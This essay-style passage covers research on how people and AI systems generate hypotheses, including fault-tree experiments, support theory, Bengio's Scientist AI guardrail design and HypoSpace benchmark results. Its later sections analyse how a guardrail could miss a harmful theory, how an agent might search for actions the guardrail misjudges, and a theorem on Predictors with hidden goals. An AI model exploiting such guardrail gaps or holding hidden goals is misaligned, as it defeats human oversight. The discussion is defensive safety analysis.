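On the first short tree, "all other problems" should have risen sixfold, but it less than doubled. The students answered almost as if the missing causes did not exist. The missing branches had accounted for 39 per cent, so ignoring them would multiply the other shares by 1.64, by the same rule as in the Mercury example. The battery would then get 43 per cent, the fuel system 32, the engine 12 and everything else 13. Students given the second short tree noticed slightly more of what was missing. They gave "all other problems" 23 per cent, compared with about 17 if they had ignored the missing branches completely and 61 if they had accounted for them correctly.

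Fischhoff and colleagues got the same result in a second study. People in that study who saw a short tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start.

They then tested professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience. The 13 who saw the full tree assigned 6.0 per cent to "all other problems". The 16 who saw the first short tree assigned it 21.5 per cent, when the correct figure was 44.1. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students, which seems too harsh. Mechanics who ignored the missing branches would have answered about 10 per cent, so these made roughly a third of the necessary correction, while the students with the same tree made almost none. The groups are too small for a firm comparison, but in an experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were also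 less biased, though they still did not correct fully for what was missing.

The "correct" figures are other people's estimates, not repair records, so the experiment shows only that people's answers depend on which causes they see. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, set out to separate three possible reasons for this. People may not recall the missing causes (availability), which is the only one of the three that is a failure to think of something. They may recall the causes but be unsure where they belong, and count a loose cable, for example, as a battery problem (ambiguity). Or they may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important (credibility).

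Fox and Clemen suggest another reason in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005). They think people start by giving every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little. An equal share is 14 per cent with seven categories and 25 per cent with four, or 1.75 times as much. The students' figure for "all other problems" rose by a factor of 1.8 on the first short tree, so they may have been responding only to the length of the list, without thinking about missing causes.

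Fox and Rottenstreich found a related effect in 2003. When people are asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, they tend towards a probability of one half, because the question suggests two possibilities. When asked which day will be hottest, they tend towards one seventh. A later replication, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, supported the effect but found that it depends on context more than expected.

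### How many explanations people produce

The psychologist Charles Gettys and his colleagues at the University of Oklahoma asked people to make the lists themselves. *Hypothesis Generation* (Gettys, Manning and colleagues, 1980) summarises three years of this work for the US Office of Naval Research.

Tom Mehle gave descriptions of faulty cars to expert mechanics and to students who knew something about cars, and asked them to think aloud about possible causes. The mechanics produced an average of 3.36 causes per problem and the students 3.43. Mehle then pooled everyone's answers and removed the illogical ones, which left 17.8 causes per problem. From the overlap between people's lists, he estimated that about 21.5 were logically possible, so a typical participant had thought of less than a fifth of them.

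Participants also estimated the probability that the true cause was on their own list. If two people with entirely different lists each say 80 per cent, their estimates add up to 160 per cent, so at least one of them is overconfident. Mehle applied the same reasoning to the pooled list and got a total probability of 5.04, although a probability cannot exceed 1.

Mehle could not tell whether some of the causes people missed were too far-fetched to matter, but other experiments by the Oklahoma group avoid this problem. Participants read which courses a student had taken and listed the student's possible majors. The researchers used 166,858 enrolment records to calculate the probability of each major given those courses. They scored each list by adding up the probabilities of the majors on it, which gives the chance that the list includes the student's actual major.

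Participants were told to leave out any major with a probability below 2 per cent, so a perfect list would have scored 89 per cent. Senior students scored 48 per cent, and professional advisers, whose job was to help students choose courses, scored 51 per cent.

The researchers then let people add majors from a list a computer had compiled from other people's suggestions. Scores rose to 57 per cent for the students and 60 per cent for the advisers. People could recognise some good answers they had failed to recall. But the computer's list was itself made from human memories, and even the advisers who used it missed about a third of what a perfect list would have contained.

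People consistently overestimated how complete a list of majors was, and they did so more for lists they had written themselves than for lists the researchers supplied. Gettys and colleagues write that people feel "fat and happy" about their lists when they should feel "thin and worried". To find out why people were overconfident, the researchers asked one group to name some of the majors *not* on the list before judging it, and showed another group examples of them. Both groups became less overconfident. This is better evidence for poor recall than the fault trees provide, because people changed their estimates when the missing possibilities came to mind. Poor recall also explains why people do not notice that their lists are incomplete. They check a list by trying to think of something missing, which is unreliable for the same reason the list was short.

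People in the Oklahoma experiments also seemed to recall a candidate hypothesis using two or three of the facts they were given, and then check it against the rest. Checking took 0.7 seconds per fact, while coming up with a hypothesis took 1.8. An earlier study by Gettys and Stanley Fisher found that people mostly looked for new hypotheses when new data contradicted the ones they had. People who search this way would miss the rivals Stanford describes, because the evidence that fits those rivals also fits the accepted theory and so doesn't prompt a search.

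Having one explanation also affects which others people think of. In another experiment, participants had to identify a mystery place that had unusual smells, was open only during business hours, and was somewhere people spent only a short time. Those who first heard that it could be a bakery tended to suggest restaurants and flower shops, while those who heard that it could be a dump tended to suggest chemical plants and public toilets. When the researchers asked for a place that fitted the facts "for another reason", the participants who thought of one showed almost no bias afterwards.

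### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general account of such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They argue that people attach probabilities to *descriptions* of events, not to the events themselves. Each description A has some support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B)).

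Tversky and Koehler use "unpacking" to mean spelling out what a description includes. Unpacking a hypothesis raises its support, and so its judged probability, even though it still covers exactly the same events. The judged probability falls when the alternative hypothesis is unpacked instead.

The fault-tree result was one of the findings the theory was meant to explain. The first short tree named three branches (battery, fuel and engine) and grouped everything else as "all other problems". Students who saw it gave the three branches 85.7 per cent and the other problems 14.0 per cent, so the other problems had about 0.16 times as much support as the three branches. Students who saw the full tree, which spelled out most of the other problems, gave 53.3 per cent to the same three branches and 46.8 per cent to everything else, a ratio of about 0.88. If the three branches had the same support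 in both groups, the other problems had more than five times as much support when most of them were spelled out.

The theory also predicts that when people consider just two possibilities, their probabilities for them add up to 100 per cent, but that when they judge three or more separately, the total is usually higher. Tversky and Koehler confirmed the main predictions in experiments, and found that the excess over 100 per cent is larger when people judge probabilities than when they judge frequencies. The students in the car experiment judged frequencies, so their errors might have been larger if they had been asked about probabilities.

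A catch-all hypothesis is the extreme case of an implicit description, because nobody can unpack it. If support theory is right, people who estimate a catch-all's probability by intuition will probably set it too low. This counts against Savage's confidence that "something else" usually deserves only a very small prior, though it does not show what the right prior is.

### Thinking as sampling

Support theory does not explain how people come up with examples in the first place. Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman, in *Where do hypotheses come from?* (2017), propose a mechanism. They start from a puzzle. People reason almost as Bayes' rule requires when the hypotheses are in front of them, but make systematic errors when they have to generate the hypotheses themselves. Their explanation is that the mind approximates Bayes' rule by sampling, using a procedure like one that statisticians call Markov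 chain Monte Carlo. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Start with some hypothesis, perhaps one that the question mentions.
2. Propose another, usually one similar to it.
3. Multiply prior by likelihood for each. If the new hypothesis has the higher product, move to it. If its product is lower, move to it only some of the time. If its product is a quarter of the old one's, for example, move one time in four.
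4. Record the current hypothesis, whether or not it has changed.
5. Repeat, then take each hypothesis's share of the records as its probability.

Like Salmon's comparisons, step 3 uses only the ratio between two hypotheses, so the sampler doesn't need a complete list or the total probability of the evidence. If it runs long enough, the shares approach the correct posteriors.

People stop sampling early, however. Suppose a hypothesis has a true posterior of 5 per cent. Ten independent draws would miss it about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰), and a hundred would miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. A hypothesis that the sampler never visits gets a probability of zero, and the probability it should have had is spread over the others. In practice the draws are not independent, because each proposal usually resembles the last hypothesis, so a short run tends to miss whole groups of hypotheses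 far from where it started.

The model reproduces several known errors of judgement. People's estimates stay too close to the number they start from, which makes sense if the sampler has not had time to move far. The average of two guesses by the same person tends to be better than one guess, as it would if the second came from a fresh set of samples. Adding implausible options to a list can make people more confident in the best one, perhaps because the sampler uses its few steps on those options and never reaches a plausible alternative.

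The model also predicts, contrary to support theory, that spelling out a possibility can make it seem less likely. Suppose someone asks how likely it is that an electrical fault stopped a car. If the question mentions a flat battery, the sampler starts at a probable cause that it might otherwise have missed, so the estimate should rise. If the question mentions wires chewed by mice, the sampler starts among improbable causes, and if it stops before reaching the probable ones, the estimate should fall. Dasgupta and colleagues produced both effects in the same kind of experiment by changing how typical the examples were.

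The experiments only partly confirmed another of the model's predictions, about the effects of time pressure and of doing a second mental task at the same time. This is a weakness, because the model attributes people's errors to taking too few samples, and both conditions should make them take even fewer.

A person's final answer alone does not show whether they rejected an explanation or never thought of it. This difficulty affects all such work, and it also arose over Darwin and the common-cause idea. Bonawitz and Griffiths (2010) address it in *Deconfounding Hypothesis Generation and Evaluation in Bayesian Models*.

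### From the laboratory to science

These experiments mostly test quick judgements. Gettys and colleagues say they studied the first few seconds of generating a hypothesis, not the months a scientist may spend checking one. Under the sampling model, extra time should help a great deal. Scientists can also get ideas they would not have recalled alone from colleagues, libraries and surprising results.

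The evidence on expertise is limited too. The Oklahoma group chose tasks that students could do as well as experts, which left the experts little room to show an advantage. The group claimed only that the experts they tested also produced incomplete lists and overrated them, not that expertise is unimportant.

One of their experiments bears on the objection that a scientific community thinks of more than any of its members. The majors listed by people working alone had a 33.5 per cent chance of including the true one, compared with 42.7 per cent for groups of four working together. Pooling the lists of four people who had worked separately gave 54.0 per cent. A group of four did about as well as the pooled lists of 1.8 individuals, so working together lost much of the benefit of having four people.

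Pooling helped less than it would have if people had missed the true major independently of one another. In that case, four separate lists would have included it about 80 per cent of the time (1 − 0.665⁴). The shortfall suggests that people tend to miss the same things. Each additional person also helped less, and the improvement usually levelled off at between 15 and 20 people. These results support the view that a community does better than an individual, but by less than its size suggests. However, four people in a laboratory are a poor model of rival research groups, whose members may spend years trying to prove one another wrong.

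Slovic and colleagues give examples of professionals who did have time and colleagues. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables ran too close together. These cases show that teams of experts can overlook serious possibilities, but not how often they do, because Slovic and colleagues chose cases where something had gone wrong.

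The most important difference from the historical cases is that participants in the experiments already knew the ideas they missed. The students knew that cars have ignition systems, and the advisers knew which majors their university offered. The sampling model has the same limit, because the modellers define its full set of hypotheses in advance and a long enough run would reach every one. In 1800, nobody could have recalled general relativity, because nobody had yet conceived it. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that people misjudge how complete their lists are than that they cannot invent new theories. Whether the participants are people or, as in more recent tests, AI models, an experimenter can count omissions only against a list that somebody has already written.

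## How the Scientist AI proposal generates and weighs hypotheses

An AI system that weighs explanations by Bayes' rule is also limited to scoring the explanations that something has produced. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, wants to build such a system, called Scientist AI. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to develop it. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, philanthropists provided $40 million.

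Bengio proposed the Scientist AI for safety reasons. AI companies train their models to imitate people and then to give answers that users approve of, and he argues that both kinds of training can give a model goals nobody chose. The Scientist AI would only estimate how probable statements are. Researchers could use it to generate and compare hypotheses, and developers could use it as a guardrail for other AI systems.

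*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out a research plan for the Scientist AI design without equations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical version in which the parts have different names.

### Generating theories and averaging over them

The 2025 design has two parts. A *world model* generates theories about what causes what, and an *inference machine* answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions. Ideally, the world model generates each theory in proportion to its posterior probability, so more probable theories count for more in the average.

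Bengio and colleagues want to average the predictions of different theories because two theories may explain the data equally well, but only one may predict that an action will do harm. Ordinary training can settle on either theory, and a system that settled on the one predicting no harm would report no risk. If the two theories have equal posteriors, and one gives an 80 per cent chance of harm while the other gives zero, the average is 40 per cent. Averaging is a sensible response to transient underdetermination, but it works only if the world model generates both theories.

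The prior favours short theories. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior probability, so a theory ten bits longer than its rival has a prior 1,024 times lower. The longer theory can reach the same posterior probability only if it makes the data 1,024 times as probable as its rival does.

The design separates the world model from the inference machine because it is often easier to state how something works than to work out the consequences. The rules of Go fit on a page, but a program needs a large neural network to play it well. A compact world model could therefore simulate as many examples as the available computing power allows, and the inference machine could learn from them. But the simulations follow the world model's theories, so they would leave out anything missing from those theories.

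A theory can also lose weight because its consequences are hard to calculate, since an inference machine with limited computing power will tend to underestimate how well such a theory fits the data. Bengio and colleagues use this to explain why the system would rely on chemistry for large molecules, where calculations from quantum physics require too much computation. The same tendency could count against a correct new theory. Rowbottom's example of Newton's mechanics, which physicists were still learning to apply a century after Newton's death, suggests that even a very good theory could be underrated in this way.

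### Training a network to propose theories

Nobody can calculate the average exactly, because it covers too many theories. Markov chain Monte Carlo, the sampling procedure that Dasgupta and colleagues used as a model of human thought, can approximate it, but the procedure has to run again for each question and may take a very long time to move between distant groups of theories. *Amortized inference* does most of the computation in advance, by training a neural network once so that it can answer many questions quickly. One method uses *GFlowNets* (generative flow networks), which learn to generate objects with probabilities proportional to a score. A theory's score is its prior times its likelihood, which can be calculated without adding up the scores of all theories. If three theories score 6, 3 and 1, a perfectly trained GFlowNet generates them 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time. A network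 trained only to get the highest score might always generate the first.

This is an improvement on eliminative inference, which would leave only the first theory. It is still unclear whether the method works at the necessary scale. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had tried it only on short theories in particular domains, with networks much smaller than those of leading AI models.

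### The Predictor and the Explainer

In the 2026 design, a *Predictor* estimates the probability that a statement is true in a given context. An *Explainer* proposes other statements to consider in making that estimate, and the Predictor scores them. These statements are *latent*, meaning that the data do not directly show whether they are true. LawZero's non-technical overview, *The Scientist AI*, describes the arrangement as a generator held accountable by a neutral estimator.

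The training data separate facts from claims. If the Flat Earth Society publishes a claim that the Earth is accelerating upwards, the data record only that the society published it. The claim itself becomes a latent statement, to which the Predictor assigns a probability. Measurements, proofs and the results of computer programs can enter the data as facts. A published scientific theory enters as a claim, so the system does not have to accept it just because most scientists do.

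The Predictor can answer a question directly, or it can average over latent statements from the Explainer. Suppose the question is whether a new drug will damage a patient's liver, and the Explainer suggests the statement that the drug blocks a certain enzyme. The Predictor gives that statement a probability of 20 per cent. It puts the risk of damage at 60 per cent if the statement is true and 5 per cent if it is false. The average is

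0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.16,

or 16 per cent. If the Predictor's direct answer were 8 per cent, the two routes would disagree.

Bengio and colleagues expect direct answers to be less coherent, and their training objective penalises disagreement between the two routes. *Latent Coherence* (2026), a paper from outside LawZero, examines whether today's leading language models give matching answers by both routes without this training.

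Agreement between the two routes would not show that the Explainer had generated every important hypothesis. In the drug example, the 5 per cent has to cover every other way the drug might damage the liver, including ways nobody has thought of. The possibility that the enzyme statement is false is therefore a catch-all hypothesis, and the 5 per cent is the kind of likelihood that Salmon called intractable. The Predictor will still supply a number. If the right number were 30 per cent, the risk would be 36 per cent instead of 16, and the two routes could agree on either figure.

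The Explainer also affects what the Predictor learns. During training, the Explainer generates latent statements that might explain the data, and the Predictor improves by assigning probabilities to them. The Predictor gets no such training on a statement that the Explainer never generates, but it may still be able to estimate that statement's probability later by generalising from similar ones.

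### Whether the language can express the true theory

A theory can have a probability only if it can be expressed in the system's language. Bengio and colleagues make this a formal requirement. Their realizability assumption is that the class of models contains at least one correct causal model, meaning one that implies the true probability of every event. Every model in the class also has a prior above zero.

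The Scientist AI proposal supports the requirement by pointing out that its language for hypotheses includes natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length. It also cites the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a computer program can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following fixed steps. It concludes that this language can express every known scientific model.

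This is a much better position than a statistician is in when considering only straight lines, or an astronomer when considering only changes to the exponent in Newton's law. Laws of nature that no program could calculate would violate the requirement, but none of the historical cases involves such laws. General relativity, genetics and the quantum theory of light can all be expressed in mathematics or code.

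In those cases, however, the main problem was that scientists had not conceived of the rival theories, even though the theories were expressible. Darwin could have stated the common-cause theory in ordinary English, as Galton later did. Einstein needed mathematics that did not exist in Newton's day, but Newton could in principle have defined it, as later mathematicians did.

The choice of language can also favour familiar ideas. A theory takes longer to state if it has to define concepts that the language has no names for. If general relativity took 20 more bits to state than a rival because it had to define curved space and time, its prior would be about a million times lower. Enough data would overcome this penalty, but the theory might get little weight until then. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues called the choice of language an important question.

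### Whether the system will generate it

Even short theories are too numerous for a system to check one by one, so it has to guess where the good ones are. A program of 125 characters takes up 1,000 bits, and there are about 10³⁰¹ different strings of that length.

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to exploring a landscape in which each place is a theory and its height is the theory's probability, so good theories are mountains. The explorer cannot see the landscape and has only an altimeter that shows the height of the current spot. The explorer can use the mountains already found to guess where others might be, but cannot be sure of finding them all without visiting every spot.

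Bengio and colleagues say that this parallels scientific research. Until scientists find a better theory, they may not know where to look for it, or even that it exists. Checking every valid theory would take more computing power than anyone could have, so "scientific knowledge is always provisional". Stanford describes scientists' situation similarly, although Bengio and colleagues reach their view by thinking about search instead of history.

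The Mercury example shows how a network could miss a high-scoring theory without detection. A network that had visited only the four explanations available in 1900 could learn to generate them in exact proportion to their scores, so its error on those four would be zero. General relativity would have scored more than three times as high as the best of them, but if the network never visited it, nothing in the training signal would indicate that a theory was missing.

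A GFlowNet has an advantage here because its developers can train it on theories it would not yet propose, including ones from regions where its approximation is poor. It may also generalise from known theories to new ones. But someone, or some part of the system, still has to choose which regions to try.

Bengio and colleagues distinguish missing a mountain, meaning a cluster of probable hypotheses, from finding one and misjudging its shape. They think the second problem is easier because methods exist for estimating a network's error and putting a margin around its answers. They offer no comparable way to estimate what the network has missed.

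The 2026 mathematics distinguishes the true probabilities, the ideal posterior and the Predictor's estimates. The ideal posterior covers every theory in the language, so under the realizability assumption it has no unconceived alternatives, though it can still be wrong if the data are poor or misleading. The problem of missing theories arises in the Predictor's estimates, which only approximate the ideal posterior with limited computing power. Human scientists have no ideal posterior to aim at, but they also fall short of what their evidence would support if they could consider every theory.

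### Supplying every theory people have proposed

One remedy in the 2025 paper is to give the system every existing human scientific theory as a hypothesis and have it score each one by its prior and likelihood. Bengio and colleagues claim only that this would keep the system from overlooking a theory someone had already proposed, not that it would find better ones.

The 2026 paper contains a version of this remedy. Whenever a question involves someone's claim, the Explainer must include the claim's truth among its latent statements, so the Predictor has to evaluate both whether the claim is true and why the person made it.

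This could have rescued Mendel's theory, which was in print but neglected. A system with his paper in its data would not ignore it because he was a friar or because few biologists cited him. The 2026 rule applies when a question involves Mendel's claim, but the system would still have to recognize that the paper bears on questions that aren't about peas, such as why children resemble their grandparents. If Olby is right that Mendel was writing only about hybrids, the Explainer would also have to come up with the general theory of heredity.

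The remedy could help with new theories as well as recover old ones. The Explainer can suggest several statements together with a structure linking them, so it might combine ideas that no person had combined. A scientist who thought of a new theory could also state it and have the Predictor assess it. General relativity, for example, could have received a first assessment in 1915 without a patron or favourable referee.

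But the remedy cannot supply a theory that nobody has stated. A system given every physics paper published by 1900 would still have had to invent general relativity. The same is true of common-cause theories of heredity if nobody had stated one by 1868. The remedy therefore addresses neglected alternatives, but not the unconceived ones that concern Stanford.

Choosing better experiments would be of limited help if the system has not generated the correct theory. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed training a network to suggest experiments whose results would most reduce uncertainty about which theory is true. The system calculates this by comparing its theories' predictions. If all four explanations of Mercury's motion predicted the same path for starlight passing the Sun, measuring that path could not help to choose between them, so the system would give the experiment no value, even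 though it would be one of the best tests of general relativity. People could still run the experiment for other reasons, and a surprising result would then become new data for the system to explain.

### A guardrail that misses a theory

The 2025 guardrail uses the system's theories to estimate the probability that another AI's action will do harm, and rejects the action if the estimate is above a threshold. It can also reject an action that is harmful under only one plausible interpretation of a safety rule, as long as the system has generated that interpretation.

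Suppose an AI agent asks to release a chemical into a reservoir to kill algae. Every theory the guardrail has generated gives a 0.1 per cent chance of serious harm. There is also a theory it has not generated, on which the chemical reacts with something in the water to form a poison. Given all the evidence, that theory deserves 30 per cent of the posterior, and it gives harm a probability of 90 per cent. By the rule for averaging listed and missing theories, the correct probability is

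0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.2707,

or about 27 per cent. A guardrail with a threshold of 1 per cent would let the action through, because its own estimate is only 0.1 per cent.

Lowering the threshold to 0.05 per cent would stop the release, but it would also stop every other action to which the guardrail assigns the same risk, including those for which no theory is missing.

The 2026 guardrail uses a slightly different rule. It compares the odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it doesn't, and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the odds too much. In the reservoir example, if the chance of harm is 0.05 per cent when nobody releases the chemical, releasing it roughly doubles the odds on the listed theories. With the missing theory included, the odds rise about 740-fold. A limit of a tenfold rise, for example, would separate the two cases, but the guardrail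 would calculate only the smaller rise.

### What the authors say in reply

Bengio and colleagues expect these errors to become rarer with more computing power. In both designs, the training objective has a single best solution, the ideal posterior. More computing power lets the network search more widely and approximate that solution more closely. By contrast, a model that imitates human answers can keep improving only while it has suitable human data.

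The 2026 paper makes this expectation an explicit assumption. It assumes that, among the questions people will actually ask the Predictor after training, the share on which it differs noticeably from the ideal posterior falls towards zero as training continues.

Bengio and colleagues prove from this that unjustified confidence becomes rare. At one setting of their definition, the Predictor fails if it gives a statement a probability below 5 per cent when the posterior gives it more than 10 per cent, or above 95 per cent when the posterior gives it less than 90. The reservoir case is a failure of the first kind, because the Predictor gave 0.1 per cent when it should have given 27. The proof therefore covers this sort of case, but it assumes that the search succeeds often enough. It does not show that the Explainer will find the missing theory, or how much computing power that would take.

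The Scientist AI proposal also warns that any Predictor with finite training may be overconfident on some rare questions. It compares this to how a well-established theory can fail when experiments test it under new conditions. Newton's mechanics failed in this way for very fast objects.

Even rare failures may be serious for a guardrail. A guardrail that checked a million actions a day and misjudged one in 100,000 would make about ten mistakes daily. Mistakes would be much more common if a capable agent, trying to get a harmful action approved, searched for actions that the guardrail misjudges. The theorems do not cover questions designed to deceive the guardrail.

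As a further safeguard, Bengio (2025) says that people should not take an action if the system is unsure whether it is harmful. His talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, is about drawing out the knowledge held in AI systems, or "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). He argues that a well-trained system may omit something it could work out, but that people can trust its highly confident answers. He adds that this holds as data and computing power increase.

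Abstention is useful when the system's estimates reflect its uncertainty. If the guardrail had generated the poison theory but could not determine whether it was right, the estimated probability of harm would have been high enough to block the release. In the example, the guardrail had not generated the theory and rated the action as very likely safe. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding a separate estimate of the Predictor's error, which might make the guardrail more cautious about unfamiliar chemicals. This would help if the network classifies situations with missing theories as unusual.

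A more promising reply is that the Predictor can answer directly, giving a good estimate without stating a theory. It might learn from records of past accidents that chemicals with a certain structure often poison reservoirs, and estimate a high risk without explaining how they do it. Astronomers could likewise predict Mercury's position by adding the observed extra motion to their calculations, though they could not explain it. The reservoir calculation therefore applies fully only if the Predictor's direct estimates also fail to reflect the missing danger.

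This kind of prediction depends on having relevant past cases. The data included Mercury's extra motion but no measurements of starlight bending near the Sun. The 2026 design requires future events to follow causal mechanisms that were already at work in the past, as gravity was. But past data may not clearly show what such a mechanism will do in new conditions. Direct answers are therefore likely to help more with familiar dangers than with the first use of a new technology.

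### What the safety theorem covers

The main safety theorem concerns a different danger, that training might produce a Predictor with hidden goals. It shows that the probability of getting such a dangerous Predictor is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with about the same error. The second is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share.

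Bengio and colleagues argue that the first number is tiny because serious harm usually requires many errors that fit together. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users for serious harm to occur. If each error had an independent probability of 1 per cent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this as an illustration and say the theorem does not assume independence.

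A missing theory can produce correlated errors without any hidden goal. Suppose the Predictor lacks any theory in which constant reassurance slowly makes some users more dependent and unwell. It might underestimate the risk of all 10,000 messages for the same reason. If one training run in a hundred left this gap, the probability of all the errors occurring together would be close to 1 per cent.

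The paper excludes harm from honest, *uncoordinated* mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, but this mistake would be honest and coordinated. A Predictor that made it could count as dangerous, because the paper defines danger by the harm that the ideal posterior expects, whatever caused the error. The theorem would still hold, but the argument that dangerous Predictors are extremely rare would be weaker. Training might also multiply their share, since different training runs on the same human writings could leave the same gap.

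The theorem also measures safety against the ideal posterior, not against what is true. Bengio and colleagues say the theorem does not settle whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to identify the relevant dangers. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, says the argument does not cover one-off honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built on the Predictor.

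None of this has yet been tried in a working Scientist AI that outsiders can examine. In late November 2026, LawZero listed design papers and an experiment on whether existing language models can detect disturbances to their internal activity, but no results from a prototype. The tests proposed in the 2026 paper include rewording questions to see whether the answers change, and searching for dangerous Predictors among those with similar errors. These would test important assumptions but would not directly measure how many good theories the Explainer misses.

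### How far the comparison with scientists holds

Like human scientists, the system would search a vast range of theories without being able to tell when it had found all the serious ones, which is the similarity that matters most to Stanford. It would also learn largely from what people have written, so it could inherit their assumptions. A system trained on the biology of 1868 would find many descriptions of reproduction as a kind of growth, the view that made the common-cause theory hard for Darwin to see.

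In other respects, a Scientist AI would have advantages over human scientists. It could propose and score far more theories than a person, and it would not need to protect a career or persuade a funding panel. Its training would encourage it to keep considering several theories, whereas Darwin still defended pangenesis after reading Galton's alternative.

Members of a scientific community have different training and often disagree, which is an advantage a single system may lack. A thousand copies of one Explainer would have the same gaps, so running more copies would help less than adding independent scientists. Developers could reduce this problem by training Explainers on different data, though all of them would still draw on the same human record.

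The system would also have to produce a numerical estimate where a scientist could leave the question open. Hall could write that no explanation of Mercury's motion remained, and nobody had to act on a probability that his list was complete. Unless the guardrail withholds an answer, its estimate determines whether an action goes ahead. A missing hypothesis could therefore cause immediate harm at a reservoir, whereas in astronomy it would delay a discovery.

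Finally, researchers can run tests on an AI system that they could not have run on Darwin. They can remove a known theory from its training data, supply the evidence for the theory, and count how often the system proposes it. They can then change the training method and repeat the test.

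## Controlled tests of language models as hypothesis generators

Researchers can also measure a model's hypothesis coverage without hiding a theory from it. They can set a problem small enough for a computer to list every hypothesis that fits the evidence, then count how many the model proposes. In *HypoSpace*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models such problems. They cite Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* for the point that the same observations can support several explanations, and object that most tests of AI in science accept only one answer as correct.

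### Three tasks and three measures

In the causal task, the model must infer which parts of a system, such as genes, influence which others. It receives the results of experiments that disturb one part at a time. Suppose that disturbing A changes B and C, disturbing B changes only C, and disturbing C changes nothing else. A must act on B, and B on C, but A may or may not also act on C directly. Two causal graphs therefore fit the evidence, and a complete answer includes both.

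In the block task, a language model is given a view of a grid from above and asked how blocks could be stacked on it. The view shows which squares have blocks but not how many each one has. Blocks cannot float, so if three squares are occupied and stacks can be up to three blocks high, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible arrangements.

The Boolean task is a simplified version of genetics. Each parent either has a trait or lacks it, and the model proposes a logical rule for when the offspring has it. If both parents and the offspring have the trait, the rules "mother and father" and "mother or father" both fit.

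A program checks each proposal and calculates three percentages:

- *Validity* is the share of proposals that fit all the observations.
- *Uniqueness* is the share of proposals that do not repeat an earlier one, whether or not they are valid.
- *Recovery* is the share of all the valid hypotheses that the model found.

Suppose ten hypotheses are valid and a model makes ten proposals. Eight of the proposals are valid, but three of those repeat earlier ones, and the two invalid proposals differ from each other. Validity is then 80 per cent, uniqueness is 70 per cent and recovery is 50 per cent. Chen and colleagues usually allowed as many proposals as there were valid hypotheses, so a model that made only valid, distinct proposals would recover them all.

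### What the models recovered

The table shows recovery on the hardest original version of each task, and on two larger problems that Chen and colleagues gave to three of the strongest models.

| Recovery (%) | Causal, 6 parts | Blocks, 27 valid | Boolean, hardest | Causal, 160 valid | Blocks, 125 valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 48.0 | 71.2 | 75.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2 | 95.1 | 47.4 | 72.4 | 64.8 |
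| Grok 4 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 36.5 | 57.7 | 79.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.5 | 85.2 | 36.0 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.1 | 48.7 | 23.8 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 6.7 | 14.3 | 14.1 | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.3 | 6.0 | 11.0 | – | – |

On small causal and block problems, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 found nearly every valid hypothesis. On the two larger problems, they missed between a fifth and two fifths of the valid hypotheses, although every proposal they made was valid and would have passed a test of correctness alone. GPT-5 made 160 proposals for the problem with 160 valid graphs, and about 46 were repeats.

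The Boolean scores are the lowest, but they may exaggerate the problem. Two parents who each have or lack a trait make four combinations, and a rule gives a yes or no for each, so only 2⁴ = 16 rules differ in what they predict. Chen and colleagues count many more hypotheses because they merge expressions that differ only in order, grouping or simple repetition, and count other equivalent expressions separately. For example, "mother" and "mother and (mother or father)" always give the same answer but count as two hypotheses. This can make sense in genetics, where different mechanisms may produce the same result. But Stanford's argument requires fundamentally distinct rivals, and someone who left out the longer expression would not have missed one.

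The block arrangements are also more like different values of an unknown number than rival theories. The causal graphs resemble rival theories more closely, because biologists investigate whether one gene acts on another directly.

### Why valid answers can leave most hypotheses out

Chen and colleagues explain how a generator can be right every time and still have low recovery. Suppose there are *M* valid hypotheses and the generator makes *N* independent draws from them. If it produces a particular hypothesis with probability *p* on each draw, the chance that it never produces it is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that it produces it at least once is

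1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Adding this up over all *M* hypotheses gives the expected number of different ones found. Now suppose the generator has *K* favourites, which together have probability α. Each favourite adds at most 1 to the sum, so together they add at most *K*. Each of the others adds at most *Np*, because the chance of producing something at least once in *N* draws cannot exceed *N* times the chance on one draw. The others have a total probability of 1 − α, so they add at most *N*(1 − α). The expected number of different hypotheses is therefore at most

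*K* + *N*(1 − α).

If the generator puts 99 per cent of its probability on 20 of the 160 valid hypotheses, the limit after 160 draws is 20 + 160 × 0.01 = 21.6, or 13.5 per cent of the total. Tripling the draws to 480 raises it only to 24.8. The generator would need at least 14,000 draws for the limit to reach 160.

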